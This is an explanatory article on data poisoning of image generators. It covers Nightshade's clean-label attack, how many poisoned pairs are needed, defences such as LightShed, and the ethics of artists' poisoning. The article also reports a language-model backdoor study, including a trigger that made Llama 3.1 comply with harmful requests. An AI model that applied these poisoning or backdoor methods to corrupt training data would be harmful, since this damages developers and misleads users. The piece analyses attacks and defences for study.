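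Shan and colleagues tested these pairs on four models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on about a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a filtered collection of web images with alt text. The other three were pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, which they updated on new pairs. After training, they prompted each model for the poisoned concept and used a CLIP-based classifier and human raters to judge whether the images still showed it.

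In the model trained from scratch, each concept had on average about 2,260 related clean pairs. With 500 poisoned pairs added, the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time as measured by CLIP and 82 per cent as judged by the human raters. With 1,000, these figures rose to 92 and 98 per cent. The 500 pairs made up 0.05 per cent of the training set but equalled 22 per cent of the average number of related clean pairs.

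This effect is stronger than the proportions suggest. Poisoned pairs made up 18 per cent of all the pairs related to a concept (500 out of 2,760), so a model that reproduced the mix in its training data would get about 18 per cent of its pictures wrong. One likely reason is that many of the 2,260 clean captions contain only a related word, whereas every poisoned caption names the concept itself. A word as rare as "fantasy" is in LAION-Aesthetic would appear in only about 400 of a million clean captions, fewer than the 500 poisoned ones. The success rate may also include muddled pictures that show neither concept clearly.

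### Why pretrained models gave way

The three pretrained models had already learned each concept from far more pictures, but 750 poisoned pairs were still enough for a success rate of about 85 per cent. This result is the more alarming one because people use these models.

However, Shan and colleagues updated these models on only 100,000 pairs. If "dog" appears in 0.1 per cent of captions, about 100 of those pairs would mention it, so the 750 poisoned pairs outnumbered the accurate ones by more than seven to one. The experiment shows that false pairs can override what a model has already learned when they greatly outnumber accurate ones in a short update. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if someone scattered 750 false pairs through the original training set, which contains hundreds of thousands of accurate pictures of dogs.

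Other low counts come from similar conditions. Ding and colleagues used 200 poisoned pairs in an update set of 20,000 to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw chandeliers for "bird". If "bird" is roughly as common as "dog", about 20 of the clean captions in that set contained the word. Poisoning a single concept had little effect on the model's other concepts, so a developer who checked only the general quality of the pictures could easily miss the poisoning.

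*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) reports an attack that needed even fewer poisoned samples. It made Stable Diffusion produce a particular hateful meme in response to a harmless prompt. Features of the meme appeared after five poisoned samples, and with 20 the generated images closely resembled it. Copying one specific picture is probably easier than learning to draw a whole category in varied poses and settings. The attack also reduced the quality of the model's other images, which makes it easier to notice.

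These figures, from 5 to 750, matter to companies that regularly update a public model on fresh web images. A company that updates on 100,000 pairs could be vulnerable to a few hundred false ones. For a company that trains from scratch on a web-scale dataset, the risk depends mainly on how the number of false pairs needed grows with the amount of clean data.

### The 2 per cent rule and the word "dog"

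Shan and colleagues tested this on their small model by varying the amount of clean data related to the target concept. The number of poisoned pairs needed for a successful attack grew linearly with the amount of related clean data, and was about 2 per cent of the related clean pairs.

They obtained this figure with optimised poison images, whose pixels they had altered to make each one more effective. Ordinary mislabelled pairs are much weaker. The 500 pairs in the first experiment equalled 22 per cent of the related clean data, about eleven times the optimised rate.

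If the growth stays linear, a simple formula gives the number of poisoned pairs needed:

$$N = r \times f \times D$$

- $N$ is the number of poisoned pairs.
- $D$ is the number of pairs in the whole training set.
- $f$ is the share of those pairs that relate to the concept.
- $r$ is the number of poisoned pairs needed for each related clean pair.

LAION-Aesthetic has 600 million pairs, according to Shan and colleagues. With $f$ = 0.001 for "dog", 600,000 of them relate to the word, and 2 per cent of those is 12,000. This is only 0.002 per cent of the dataset, but far more than the few hundred pairs that sufficed in the experiments. Ben Zhao, who worked on the Nightshade paper, has also said that attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models.

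The later paper by Ding and colleagues, from the same group, describes LAION-Aesthetics as having 120 million pairs, but the name covers more than one dataset. Schuhmann (2022) writes in *LAION-Aesthetics* that the first version included a subset of 120 million pairs. The second version has several overlapping subsets, including one of 600 million pairs whose images have a predicted beauty score of at least 5 out of 10. CompVis trained the first generation of Stable Diffusion on that subset, so 600 million is the better figure for a calculation about that model. The table shows how much the answer depends on the dataset size, assuming that "dog" is equally common in each set.

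| Training set | Captions with "dog" | Optimised poison (2%) | Plain mislabelled pairs (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics, first version (120 million) | 120,000 | 2,400 | 26,400 |
| LAION-Aesthetics, second version (600 million) | 600,000 | 12,000 | 132,000 |
| English part of LAION-5B (2.32 billion) | 2.32 million | 46,400 | 510,000 |

All of these numbers are rough. They extrapolate from a model trained on about a million pairs to datasets up to 2,300 times larger, and nobody has checked whether the relationship stays linear over that range. The count of 600,000 also leaves out captions that mention puppies or particular breeds, and including them would raise it. The count would be lower if many of the "dog" captions belong to pictures without a dog.

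Shan and colleagues base their argument from sparsity on the claim that a concept generally has only thousands of training samples. This is true of their small model, but "fantasy" has 240,000 pairs in the dataset of 600 million, or 0.04 per cent. The argument works better for uncommon words. A word that appears in one caption in 100,000 has 6,000 related pairs in that dataset, so at the same rates an attacker would need 120 optimised images or about 1,300 mislabelled ones.

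### When a fixed number is enough

The linear rule seems to conflict with what Souly and colleagues found, which is that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and about a twentieth of that share for the largest.

This result is hard to attribute to chance or to model size alone. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with three runs of each configuration, and for the two smallest sizes they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the same model. They measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger phrase already meant noticeably garbled output, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 in every model.

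They then tried other attacks. One made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, whether these made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. Another used fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. Here too, adding more clean data made very little difference.

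The likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, however much of it there is, whereas ten times as many image-caption pairs contain ten times as many accurate pictures of dogs. One formula can describe both cases:

$$N \approx N_0 + r\,C$$

Here $C$ is the number of clean examples that contradict the poison, and $N_0$ is the minimum number of examples a model needs to learn anything new. For a rare trigger, $C$ is close to zero, so the attacker needs about $N_0$ examples however large the dataset is. For "dog", $C$ grows with the dataset and soon outweighs $N_0$. No experiment has tested this formula as a whole, but it fits both results. It also implies that the 2 per cent rule must fail for very rare words. Under that rule, two poisoned images would be enough for a word with only 100 clean pairs, which is unlikely in training from scratch.

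The same reasoning suggests that the effect of poisoning an everyday word such as "dog" should wear off faster than a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, over more than 1,700 steps. Further training on clean image-caption pairs would keep giving the model correctly captioned pictures of dogs, and each one would directly counter the false association.

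### Tests closer to image generators

Experiments on CLIP support the idea that a small number of poisoned pairs can be enough when little clean data contradicts them. Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 400 million pairs, after poisoning 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025 per cent. The model then assigned a chosen picture to the wrong category in 60 per cent of cases. But they were changing how the model classified one particular picture, and few other pairs would have contradicted that.

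*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of poisoned captions, found that attacks on individual images stopped improving at about 35 poisoned samples per targeted image. It also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoned share constant. The success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then flattened out, so the share alone did not determine success. The attack needed more samples on YFCC, a noisier collection of Flickr photos. The study suggests this is because models find it harder to form false associations from noisy data.

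CLIP doesn't generate images, though. The closest comparison for models that do is a study by Verma and colleagues, which measured how many accurate pictures Stable Diffusion needs to learn a new face or style. Training many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person would be the most direct method, but they estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single concept. Instead, they used existing models and compared people and artists who appear in the training data with different frequencies.

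They collected 400 names in each of four groups, generated 1,000 pictures for each name, and used separate recognition models to compare the pictures with the training images. They then looked for the number of training images at which the similarity jumped. Human raters' judgements of the generated faces agreed closely with the automatic scores.

| Group | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 (2.3 billion pairs) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (5.85 billion pairs) |
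|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

The larger dataset has about 2.5 times as many pairs, but the thresholds are only 22 to 65 per cent higher. If poisoning required a fixed share of the pairs, they would be about 150 per cent higher. Verma and colleagues attribute even this increase to the newer model's different text encoder. The thresholds are also of the same order as the 250-document threshold for language models, though pictures and documents are hardly comparable units.

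These numbers are a rough estimate of $N_0$ for image generators, the minimum for learning something new in training from scratch. They don't measure how many false pairs it takes to replace something the model already knows. The study also compared different people and styles, so other differences between them could have affected the result. For example, politicians had a lower threshold than celebrities, probably because they more often appeared alone in their pictures. Only six of the 706 pictures of the television personality Cacee Cobb showed her by herself, and the model drew her poorly although her picture count was well above the threshold.

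This suggests that some poisoned pairs are more effective than others even when no pixels are altered. A clear picture of one cat probably does more to change what the model generates for "dog" than a crowded scene that happens to include a cat. An attacker can choose clear pictures, while the accurate pairs on the web contain whatever pictures people posted.

A decisive test would be to train image generators from scratch on datasets of different sizes, with the same number of false "dog" pairs in each. If the linear rule holds, the attack should weaken steadily as the datasets grow. An attack triggered by a nonsense word should work equally well in all of them. Until someone runs this experiment, the figure of 12,000 remains an estimate, and the finding about 250 documents shouldn't be applied to common words in image generators.

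### Why random mistakes do less harm

Modern networks tolerate random caption errors well, and small numbers of them can even help. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 models on deliberately corrupted data. For the text-to-image models, they swapped the captions of randomly chosen images in Conceptual Captions. They varied the corrupted share from 0 to 20 per cent.

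Models trained with up to 7.5 per cent of their captions corrupted produced more realistic and more varied pictures than models trained on the original data, and the pictures matched the prompts better. Quality declined at higher levels of corruption, although some scores still beat those of models trained with no added errors. Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified mathematical model, in which slightly noisy captions keep the generator from reproducing its training examples too closely and make it cover more of the possible images.

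Conceptual Captions has about three million pairs, so 7.5 per cent is roughly 225,000 wrong captions. Shan and colleagues needed only 500 to corrupt one word in a model trained on about a million pairs from the same collection, because their false pairs all linked that word to the same wrong concept.

Suppose that random swaps put the wrong picture with 7.5 per cent of the 600,000 captions containing "dog" in the larger LAION-Aesthetics set. That makes 45,000 mislabelled pairs, far more than the 12,000 estimated for a successful attack. But if the wrong pictures are spread evenly over 10,000 other subjects, each subject gets only four or five. Their effects on the word largely cancel out, while the 555,000 accurate pairs all link it to dogs. An attacker's 12,000 pictures would all show cats, so their effects would add up.

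Average quality scores are a poor test for poisoning. Chen and colleagues scored each model on 50,000 generated pictures. If one prompt in a thousand mentioned a dog, a model that always drew cats instead would get 50 pictures wrong, too few to change the average much. A developer is more likely to find the problem by checking each word separately, for example by looking for a cluster of cats among the training images with "dog" in the caption.

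Mislabelled pairs are "fairly easy to remove", even one at a time, Shawn Shan, the Nightshade paper's lead student author, told Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade*. To get thousands of them past filtering, an attacker has to make each picture appear to match its caption.

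## Nightshade and poison images whose captions look correct

Nightshade is a program from the University of Chicago that produces clean-label poison. For example, it can change a picture of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but an image generator's encoder represents it as something close to a cat. Training on such pictures with the truthful caption "dog" then teaches the model to draw cats when prompted for dogs. Shan and colleagues developed the method, and in January 2024 their group released it for artists who object to companies scraping their work.

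### How a dog can have the features of a cat

The denoising network of a latent diffusion model receives a picture's latent, not the picture itself. If a picture of a dog has a latent close to that of a cat, training on it with the caption "a dog on grass" has the same effect as training on a picture of a cat with that caption. After enough such pairs, the network produces cat-like latents in response to "dog", and the decoder turns them into pictures of cats.

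Nightshade searches for a change to the pixels that solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\;D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{perceptual}}\le p$$

- $x$ is the original picture, for example of a dog, and $\delta$ is the change to its pixels.
- $x_a$ is a picture of the destination concept, here a cat.
- $F$ is an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. In a latent diffusion model, the latent plays this role.
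- $D$ is the distance between two lists of features.
- $\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{perceptual}}$ estimates how visible the change is to a person, and $p$ is the upper limit on it.

The program alters the dog image to bring its features as close as possible to those of the cat image, while keeping the visible change small.

Changes too small to notice can move an image's features a long way because an encoder combines many pixels. Suppose a feature adds 5,000 brightness values and subtracts another 5,000. Raising each added value by 1 and lowering each subtracted value by 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, raises the feature by 10,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by only about 100. Real encoders are more complicated, but small changes accumulate in them in a similar way if someone tailors the changes to the encoder. Ordinary camera noise doesn't have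 this effect because it isn't tailored to the encoder.

The match is usually imperfect because the visible change is limited. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* warns that stronger poison generally alters the artwork more visibly, so an artist who wants a picture to look untouched must accept a weaker effect. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025), standard image classifiers should still recognise the altered picture. That makes it harder to catch by automatically checking whether the caption is true.

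### Why consistent poison outweighs varied clean data

Clean pictures whose captions mention "dog" vary widely. One shows a husky in snow, another a cartoon, and a third mostly carpet with a paw in the corner. The model also learns from each picture's background, pose and lighting. Nightshade's images are far more uniform. Those that poison one concept all push the model toward the same second concept, and the pictures of that second concept come from an image generator, which tends to produce typical examples.

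Suppose each training picture changes the network by one unit, but only 0.1 of the change from each clean dog picture is in a direction they all share. A thousand clean pictures then move the network 100 units in that direction, while the rest of their changes largely cancel out. If each poisoned picture moves the network 0.9 units in the opposite direction, about 111 of them offset the thousand clean ones.

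The measured advantage is larger than in this example. In Shan and colleagues' small model, one optimised image for about every 50 related clean pairs was enough for the attack to succeed.

Updating a pretrained model probably adds to the poison's advantage. The model predicts the noise in clean dog pictures fairly well, so these produce small errors and small corrections. A cat-like latent with the caption "dog" produces a larger error and, because the loss is squared error, a larger correction. This effect should shrink as the model learns the false association.

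The uniformity also lets artists poison the same word together without ever having met. If one artist's cars resembled cows and another's resembled teapots, their effects would partly cancel. The user guide therefore recommends that all pictures of cars resemble the same thing, and the program asks for a single word for each picture's main subject. The guide also recommends putting this word in the alt text, the caption or somewhere near the image. Otherwise, a scraper might pair the picture with text that never mentions a car, and the poison would affect some other word or none in particular.

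### Results in update training

The attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the target concept with 100 Nightshade images. Shan and colleagues had needed 750 mislabelled pairs to reach about the same success rate. One attack, which turned "car" into "cow" in SDXL, was highly likely to succeed with 50 images.

These results are harder to dismiss than the earlier ones with false captions. For a word like "dog", the 750 mislabelled pairs would far outnumber the accurate ones in the update set, while 100 Nightshade images would roughly match their number. The poison also had to override what the model had learned about the concept in its initial training. The figure of 100 images applies only to small update sets, though.

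An attacker who posts pictures online cannot know which company will scrape them or which encoder it will use. Shan and colleagues therefore made poison images with one of their four models and used them to train another. The attack succeeded at least 72 per cent of the time in every combination, probably because encoders trained on similar pictures learn similar features. A change that makes a dog's features more like a cat's in one encoder therefore tends to do so in others.

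That explanation is less complete for one of the four models, because DeepFloyd removes noise from pixels and has no autoencoder to turn the dog's latent into a cat's. Some of the change must survive in the pixels in a form its denoising network can learn from. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the published success rates don't cover future models with new encoders, which may be trained on pictures that artists post today.

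As poisoning changed the pictures, the attention map for the poisoned word also moved from the original object to the destination concept. This matches the chandelier-shaped map that Ding and colleagues found for "bird".

### Spread to related words

All words share the matrices in the cross-attention layers, so a correction meant for one word should also change words with similar embeddings. Shan and colleagues measured this by poisoning one concept and then prompting the model for others at various distances from it in the embedding space. These are the success rates with 100 poisoned images:

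| Distance from the poisoned concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 85% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% |
| More than 9 | 5% |

The success rate falls slowly at first and then steeply. The algebra for a single training step gives a similar curve. If two embeddings have the same length $L$ and lie a distance $d$ apart, the second word's value moves by this fraction of the first word's shift:

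$$\frac{c'\cdot c}{L^2}=1-\frac{d^2}{2L^2}$$

Because the distance is squared, a small distance barely reduces the shift. With a length of 7, chosen only for illustration, a word at distance 4.5 gets 79 per cent of the shift, and one at distance 9 gets 17 per cent. The real success rates may not follow this formula closely, since a word has to change by a certain amount before the wrong object appears. The 5 per cent success rate at long distances may also include ordinary failures to draw what the prompt asked for.

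The spread helps an attacker because users can't avoid the problem by switching to a similar word. If "dog" produces cats, "puppy" and "wolf" probably do too. But the spread also makes the damage less precise, so an artist who poisons a broad word may affect related words that other people use for unrelated purposes.

A developer is more likely to notice the problem when a whole group of related words produces cats, since a single mislabelled word could be an accident. Blocking one prompt would not repair the model, because most of the related words would still produce cats.

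### Filters that check the pair or its effect

Shan and colleagues tested several defences that a developer could apply before or during training. The most obvious is an alignment filter, which they set to wrongly discard 10 per cent of the clean pairs. At that setting, it caught 89 per cent of the mislabelled pairs but only 47 per cent of the Nightshade images.

This is a partial success, as a filter that picked at random would have caught only 10 per cent. Evidently the altered pixels often push the picture away from its caption in the filter's embedding space too. But the filter is still a weak defence, because 53 per cent of the Nightshade images get through. If those images are as effective as the rest, an attacker can keep the same ratio of poison to clean data by posting 1.7 times as many (0.9 divided by 0.53). With plain mislabelled pairs, the attacker would need about 8 times as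 many.

For "dog" in the set of 600 million pairs, this raises the estimate from 12,000 Nightshade images to about 20,000, and the estimate for mislabelled pairs from 132,000 to more than a million. The developer also loses 60 million clean pairs. A filter that strict may be acceptable for a company with billions of pairs to choose from, but the loss is more serious for a small update set of carefully chosen pictures.

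Another defence drops pairs with unusually high training loss, on the theory that poisoned pairs conflict with what the model has learned. It performed poorly because clean web images vary greatly. An unusual but correctly captioned picture of a dog can also produce a high loss, so high loss is weak evidence of poisoning.

Recaptioning did poorly as well. Here, the developer throws away the captions from the web and has a captioning model write new ones. That should work against false captions, because the model would describe a cat as a cat. With a Nightshade image, though, the original caption was already true. A captioning model that correctly recognises a dog writes "dog" again and preserves the poison. The defence would work only if the altered pixels misled the captioning model into writing "cat", which would make the caption match the latent. (An attacker can also target captioning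 models directly.)

Shan and colleagues also tried searching for gradient outliers, which are pairs that change the weights in an unusual direction, but this worked no better. Nightshade's images all change the weights in much the same direction, so they may no longer stand out once there are enough of them. All of these methods test a pair's meaning or its effect on training, and none checks the image for traces of the program that altered it.

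### LightShed

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) took that approach in *LightShed* and reported far better results. Their system detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean images in the test.

Anyone can download Nightshade, so LightShed's developers could run it and other protection tools on ordinary pictures. They had both the clean and poisoned versions of each picture, so they knew exactly which changes the tools had made. They used these examples to train an autoencoder that suppresses the content of a picture and reconstructs only the changes. Given a poisoned picture of a dog, the autoencoder should output only the faint pattern that Nightshade added, and given a clean picture, it should output a nearly blank image.

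To tell the two apart, LightShed calculates the Shannon entropy of the output, which measures how varied its values are:

$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the output that has the value $i$. A blank output has only one value and an entropy of 0, while an output spread evenly over 16 values has an entropy of 4. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as poisoned. It can then subtract the reconstructed pattern $\hat\delta$ from the picture:

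$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

At a detection rate of 99.98 per cent, only 2 in 10,000 Nightshade images would get through, so an attacker would need 60 million to get 12,000 into a training set. False alarms hardly matter to a large developer. Even if LightShed wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of web pictures, a higher rate than in the test, the developer would lose 600,000 of 600 million pairs.

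However, the figure comes from tests on known tools, and LightShed's project page describes the detection step as finding images altered with known poisoning techniques. Foerster and colleagues also report that one model can recognise the patterns of several tools, including Glaze, an earlier program from the Chicago group that protects an artist's style. This doesn't establish how well LightShed would work against a method its developers had never seen. Artists who use a public tool are in a weak position because anyone can generate unlimited examples of its output. An attacker with a private method doesn't have that problem, although the method might still leave similar traces.

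Martin and colleagues studied why the traces are so easy to find. They used four versions of each of nine artworks: the original and copies altered by Glaze, by Nightshade, and by both. They ran all 36 images through LightShed without retraining it or adjusting its threshold. In LightShed's internal features, the images clustered mainly by artwork, as expected from changes that people can barely see. Within most of these clusters, though, the Nightshade versions were separate from the originals.

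The response was strongest in the middle layers of LightShed's encoder, where a few channels reacted to poisoning across different images and styles. The changes followed the dominant lines and textures of each artwork rather than spreading evenly like random noise. Using both tools on one picture made the traces easier to detect. Nine artworks are too few to confirm a detection rate of 99.98 per cent, but the study gives a plausible reason for it, which is that the program alters even different pictures in a recognisable way.

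Other methods try to clean pictures without learning the traces of a particular tool. Martin and colleagues describe one called IMPRESS, which looks for a picture that is close to the poisoned one but hardly changes when an autoencoder compresses and restores it. This should work because a picture of a dog with a cat-like latent may look different after decoding. In tests, IMPRESS partly removed changes of the kind Glaze makes, though researchers have since disputed how well it works in realistic conditions.

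A simpler procedure adds noise to the picture, then uses an upscaling model to remove the noise along with some of the poison. Flat areas of colour are easier to clean than rough textures, which hide the changes better. In some cases, people could not reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the originals.

Cleaning may not require specialised software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to instructions, can remove protective changes, and warns that this threat may grow as the models improve. Artists can't update pictures that scrapers have already copied, but a developer can store those copies and run a better cleaning program on them years later.

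As of November 2026, the home page of the University of Chicago's *Glaze* project lists version 2.1, with changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards. The page doesn't mention LightShed or announce a new version of Nightshade.

LightShed's developers also present their work as help for artists. Hanna Foerster, the paper's lead author, said in a University of Cambridge statement, "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk". The group shares its code only on request, for research. That slows casual use but wouldn't stop a well-funded company from building something similar, since the paper describes the method and the protection tools are free to download.

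### Why artists use it

The idea behind Nightshade came partly from artists. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, Ben Zhao, who leads the project, attended a public discussion about AI and art and offered to help. He suggested, among other things, a tool that would turn art into digital junk when someone scraped it into a dataset. Karla Ortiz, one of three artists who sued Midjourney, Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023, said she would love a tool that made "bananas" come out when someone used her name in a prompt.

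Before Nightshade, the group built Glaze in four months from technology for disrupting facial recognition. Glaze is meant to stop a model from copying the style of the artist who uses it. Nightshade instead damages what the model learns about a subject, so it affects everyone who later asks the model for that subject.

In TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, illustrator Paloma McClain said she started using Glaze after learning that several AI models had been trained on her art without credit or payment. Before Nightshade's release, she expected it to have a noticeable effect if enough artists put poisoned images online. Zhao said that several companies had also asked about using Nightshade to protect their intellectual property.

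Artists have other options, but each has a drawback. They can put a robots.txt file on their websites to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone, but this works only if the scraper obeys the file. As Fast Company Middle East points out, it can also keep out search engines, and many artists depend on being found online.

Kudurru, software from the startup Spawning, detects when someone is downloading large numbers of images from a website. An artist using it can then block the downloads or send pictures that don't match the request. Sending the wrong pictures amounts to dirty-label poisoning, because the scraper pairs them with the alt text of the originals. This doesn't require altering any pixels, but an alignment filter is more likely to catch these pairs than Nightshade's.

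By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed project page. This total is a poor guide to the number of poisoned pictures online, because it doesn't separate the two programs, and one person may download several versions or never post an altered picture.

### The argument for deterrence

The Chicago group's aim with Nightshade is to put "a small incremental price" on each piece of data that companies scrape without permission, according to a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024). The group doesn't present the tool as a way to destroy image generators. If checking and cleaning scraped pictures costs more than licensing them, companies have a financial reason to ask artists first. Zhao, who wrote the Nightshade paper with Shan and colleagues, compared using the tool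 to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

Shawn Shan likewise told Keegan that poisoned pictures are very hard to separate from the clean ones on artists' websites, which he argued gives companies and artists a reason to work together. He also confirmed that Nightshade affects only pictures scraped after the artist has altered them. Companies can keep training on the clean copies they collected earlier.

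LightShed weakens Shan's argument about separation, but how much this matters depends on what a company does with the poisoned images it detects. If it discards them, artists who want to keep their work out of training succeed. If it removes the poison and trains on the cleaned images, the artists have only raised the company's costs slightly. Deterrence therefore depends on cleaning being expensive or unreliable, and work since 2025 suggests that it is becoming cheaper.

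The user guide advises artists not to label their pictures as poisoned, because companies would then filter them out and the poison would have no effect. But an artist who only wants to be left out of the training data would be happy to be filtered out. The advice makes sense if the goal is to deter scraping in general by making it risky, since a company that could easily spot every poisoned picture could safely train on the rest.

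Some supporters also defend poisoning as a form of protest. SoylentNews' 2026 essay *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form* compares it to workers slowing production or breaking machinery in fights for labour rights, but acknowledges that the legal status of poisoning is unclear. The EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, but these duties fall mainly on developers. Individuals who poison data might face charges under American or British computer misuse laws, and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service.

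The essay overstates the technical case when it says that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of any size. That number comes from Souly and colleagues' backdoor tests on language models and doesn't apply to common words in image generators.

### Harm to third parties

The main ethical objection is that poisoning can hurt people who never scraped anything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a large risk of collateral damage from attempts to corrupt AI systems. Someone who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat had no say in how the developer collected its data. Artists also can't confine the damage to the word they choose, because it has been measured spreading to related words.

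Poisoning may also harm the wrong developers. A large company can build its own version of LightShed, buy licensed pictures or keep using data it scraped years ago. University groups and small startups that train on a public list of web images, such as LAION-5B, which was intended for them, have fewer options. In the experiments, 50 to 100 poisoned images were enough when a model was updated on a small set, so a hobbyist using such a set could be easier to harm than the companies that artists are suing.

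Defenders of Nightshade can argue that artists have a right to post altered versions of their own pictures, and that a developer who takes them without permission accepts the risk. This argument is strongest against a company that ignores opt-out requests. It is weaker when a developer downloads a public dataset in good faith, or when the person affected is a user. A company could also use the technique to poison the name of a competitor's product, and no one could tell from the picture or its caption who had done it.

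Some model builders doubt that the tools cause any harm. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models*, a user's blog post on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that both Glaze and Nightshade fail to work as intended. The post is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments on either side. If it relies on training a model on a few pictures by one artist, it is also a poor test of Nightshade, which depends on many pictures that poison the same word.

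### Whether Nightshade has damaged a deployed model

Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade damaged an image generator in commercial use. Shan and colleagues' successful attacks were all on models they had trained or updated themselves.

A rough calculation also gives reason to doubt that Nightshade has done much damage. Suppose artists have posted a million Nightshade images, spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, so that each subject has 1,000. Most web pictures never enter a given training set. The larger LAION-Aesthetics set has 600 million pairs, about 1.2 per cent of the 50 billion candidates that Schuhmann and colleagues started with. At that rate, only 12 poisoned images per subject would enter the training set. Poisoning a word that appears in one caption in 100,000 would take about 120, and poisoning "dog" would take about 12,000.

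The real figures could be quite different. Artworks are more likely than average web pictures to pass a filter for attractive images, and artists probably concentrate on certain subjects, such as fantasy characters. If ten times as many of their images passed the filter, the poison might reach the threshold for some uncommon words but not for common ones. People who test a model probably wouldn't notice, because they rarely check uncommon words one by one.

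Companies also have little reason to announce that they found poison in their data or spent money removing it. This makes Nightshade's deterrent effect hard to measure, because if a company avoids artists' websites because of Nightshade, its models don't visibly show it. Developers could provide evidence by publishing how many Nightshade images they detect in new scrapes and how a model trained with those images differs from one trained without them.

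## Model collapse when many words are poisoned at once

Nightshade makes a model draw the wrong thing for one word and closely related words. When an attacker poisons hundreds of words together, the model also fails on words that nobody targeted. Ding and colleagues call this model implosion. Other researchers use "model collapse" for the slow decay of a model that trains repeatedly on its own output, whereas implosion takes a single round of training. Shan and colleagues had already seen implosion in their Nightshade experiments but had no theory of why it happens.

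### Damage to untargeted words

Ding and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of 50,000 pairs with between 100 and 500 common nouns poisoned. Each poisoned noun had 40 poisoned pairs and a randomly chosen destination concept. They then prompted the models for a seashell and a balloon, two nouns they had not poisoned. As the number of poisoned nouns rose, the pictures became less coherent and eventually showed nothing recognisable.

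When only "bird" is poisoned, its attention map shows a clear chandelier, but in an imploded model, the maps for both poisoned and unpoisoned words look like random noise. With prompts such as "a photo of book under the clock", the maps for the two objects are also nearly identical, so the cross-attention layers no longer distinguish between the words.

"Seashell" and "balloon" were both more than 4.8 away from every poisoned noun in CLIP's text space, and Ding and colleagues count words that far apart as unrelated. That limit isn't very strict, since Shan and colleagues' attacks on single concepts usually also affected words at a distance of 3 to 6. Some of the damage to supposedly unrelated words may therefore be the ordinary spread from a poisoned word to its neighbours, repeated hundreds of times.

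### Text and images as two graphs

Cross-attention is hard to analyse directly because it runs in many layers and at every denoising step. Ding and colleagues replaced it with a simpler problem, matching the points of two graphs. A graph here is a set of points joined by lines, and the weight of each line measures how similar its two points are. The points are text embeddings in one graph and image embeddings in the other. Learning to generate images from text then means learning a function that maps each text point to the right image point, with the training pairs as examples.

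The matching can be guided by a rough measure of how well an image fits a text, such as the one CLIP provides, and by the shape of the graphs. Pictures of dogs resemble pictures of wolves, and the words "dog" and "wolf" have similar embeddings, so points that are neighbours in one graph should have partners that are neighbours in the other. Both kinds of evidence are imprecise, so the model also needs training pairs, and a mislabelled pair conflicts with both kinds.

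### The alignment difficulty formula

Ding and colleagues measure the conflict with a quantity they call alignment difficulty, or AD:

$$AD=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i}D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i)\;+\;\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\Big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\Big|$$

- $N$ is the number of training pairs, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the image and caption of pair $i$.
- $D_{\text{img:txt}}$ is the distance between an image and a caption.
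- $D_{\text{img}}$ is the distance between two images, and $D_{\text{txt}}$ the distance between two captions.
- $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The first sum, the feature term, is the average mismatch between images and their own captions. The second, the structure term, compares every pair with every other and adds up the cases where the images are alike but the captions aren't, or the reverse. Ding and colleagues computed all three distances from CLIP embeddings, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and set $\alpha$ to 0.8 because the feature term had been more informative in earlier work. They reached the same conclusions with $\alpha$ set to 0.5.

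Suppose a toy training set has three pairs. Pairs A and B are different photographs of dogs with the caption "dog", and pair C is a photograph of a cat with the caption "cat". Every distance is 0 within a concept and 1 between concepts. All three captions fit their images, and the distance between any two images equals the distance between their captions, so the difficulty is 0.

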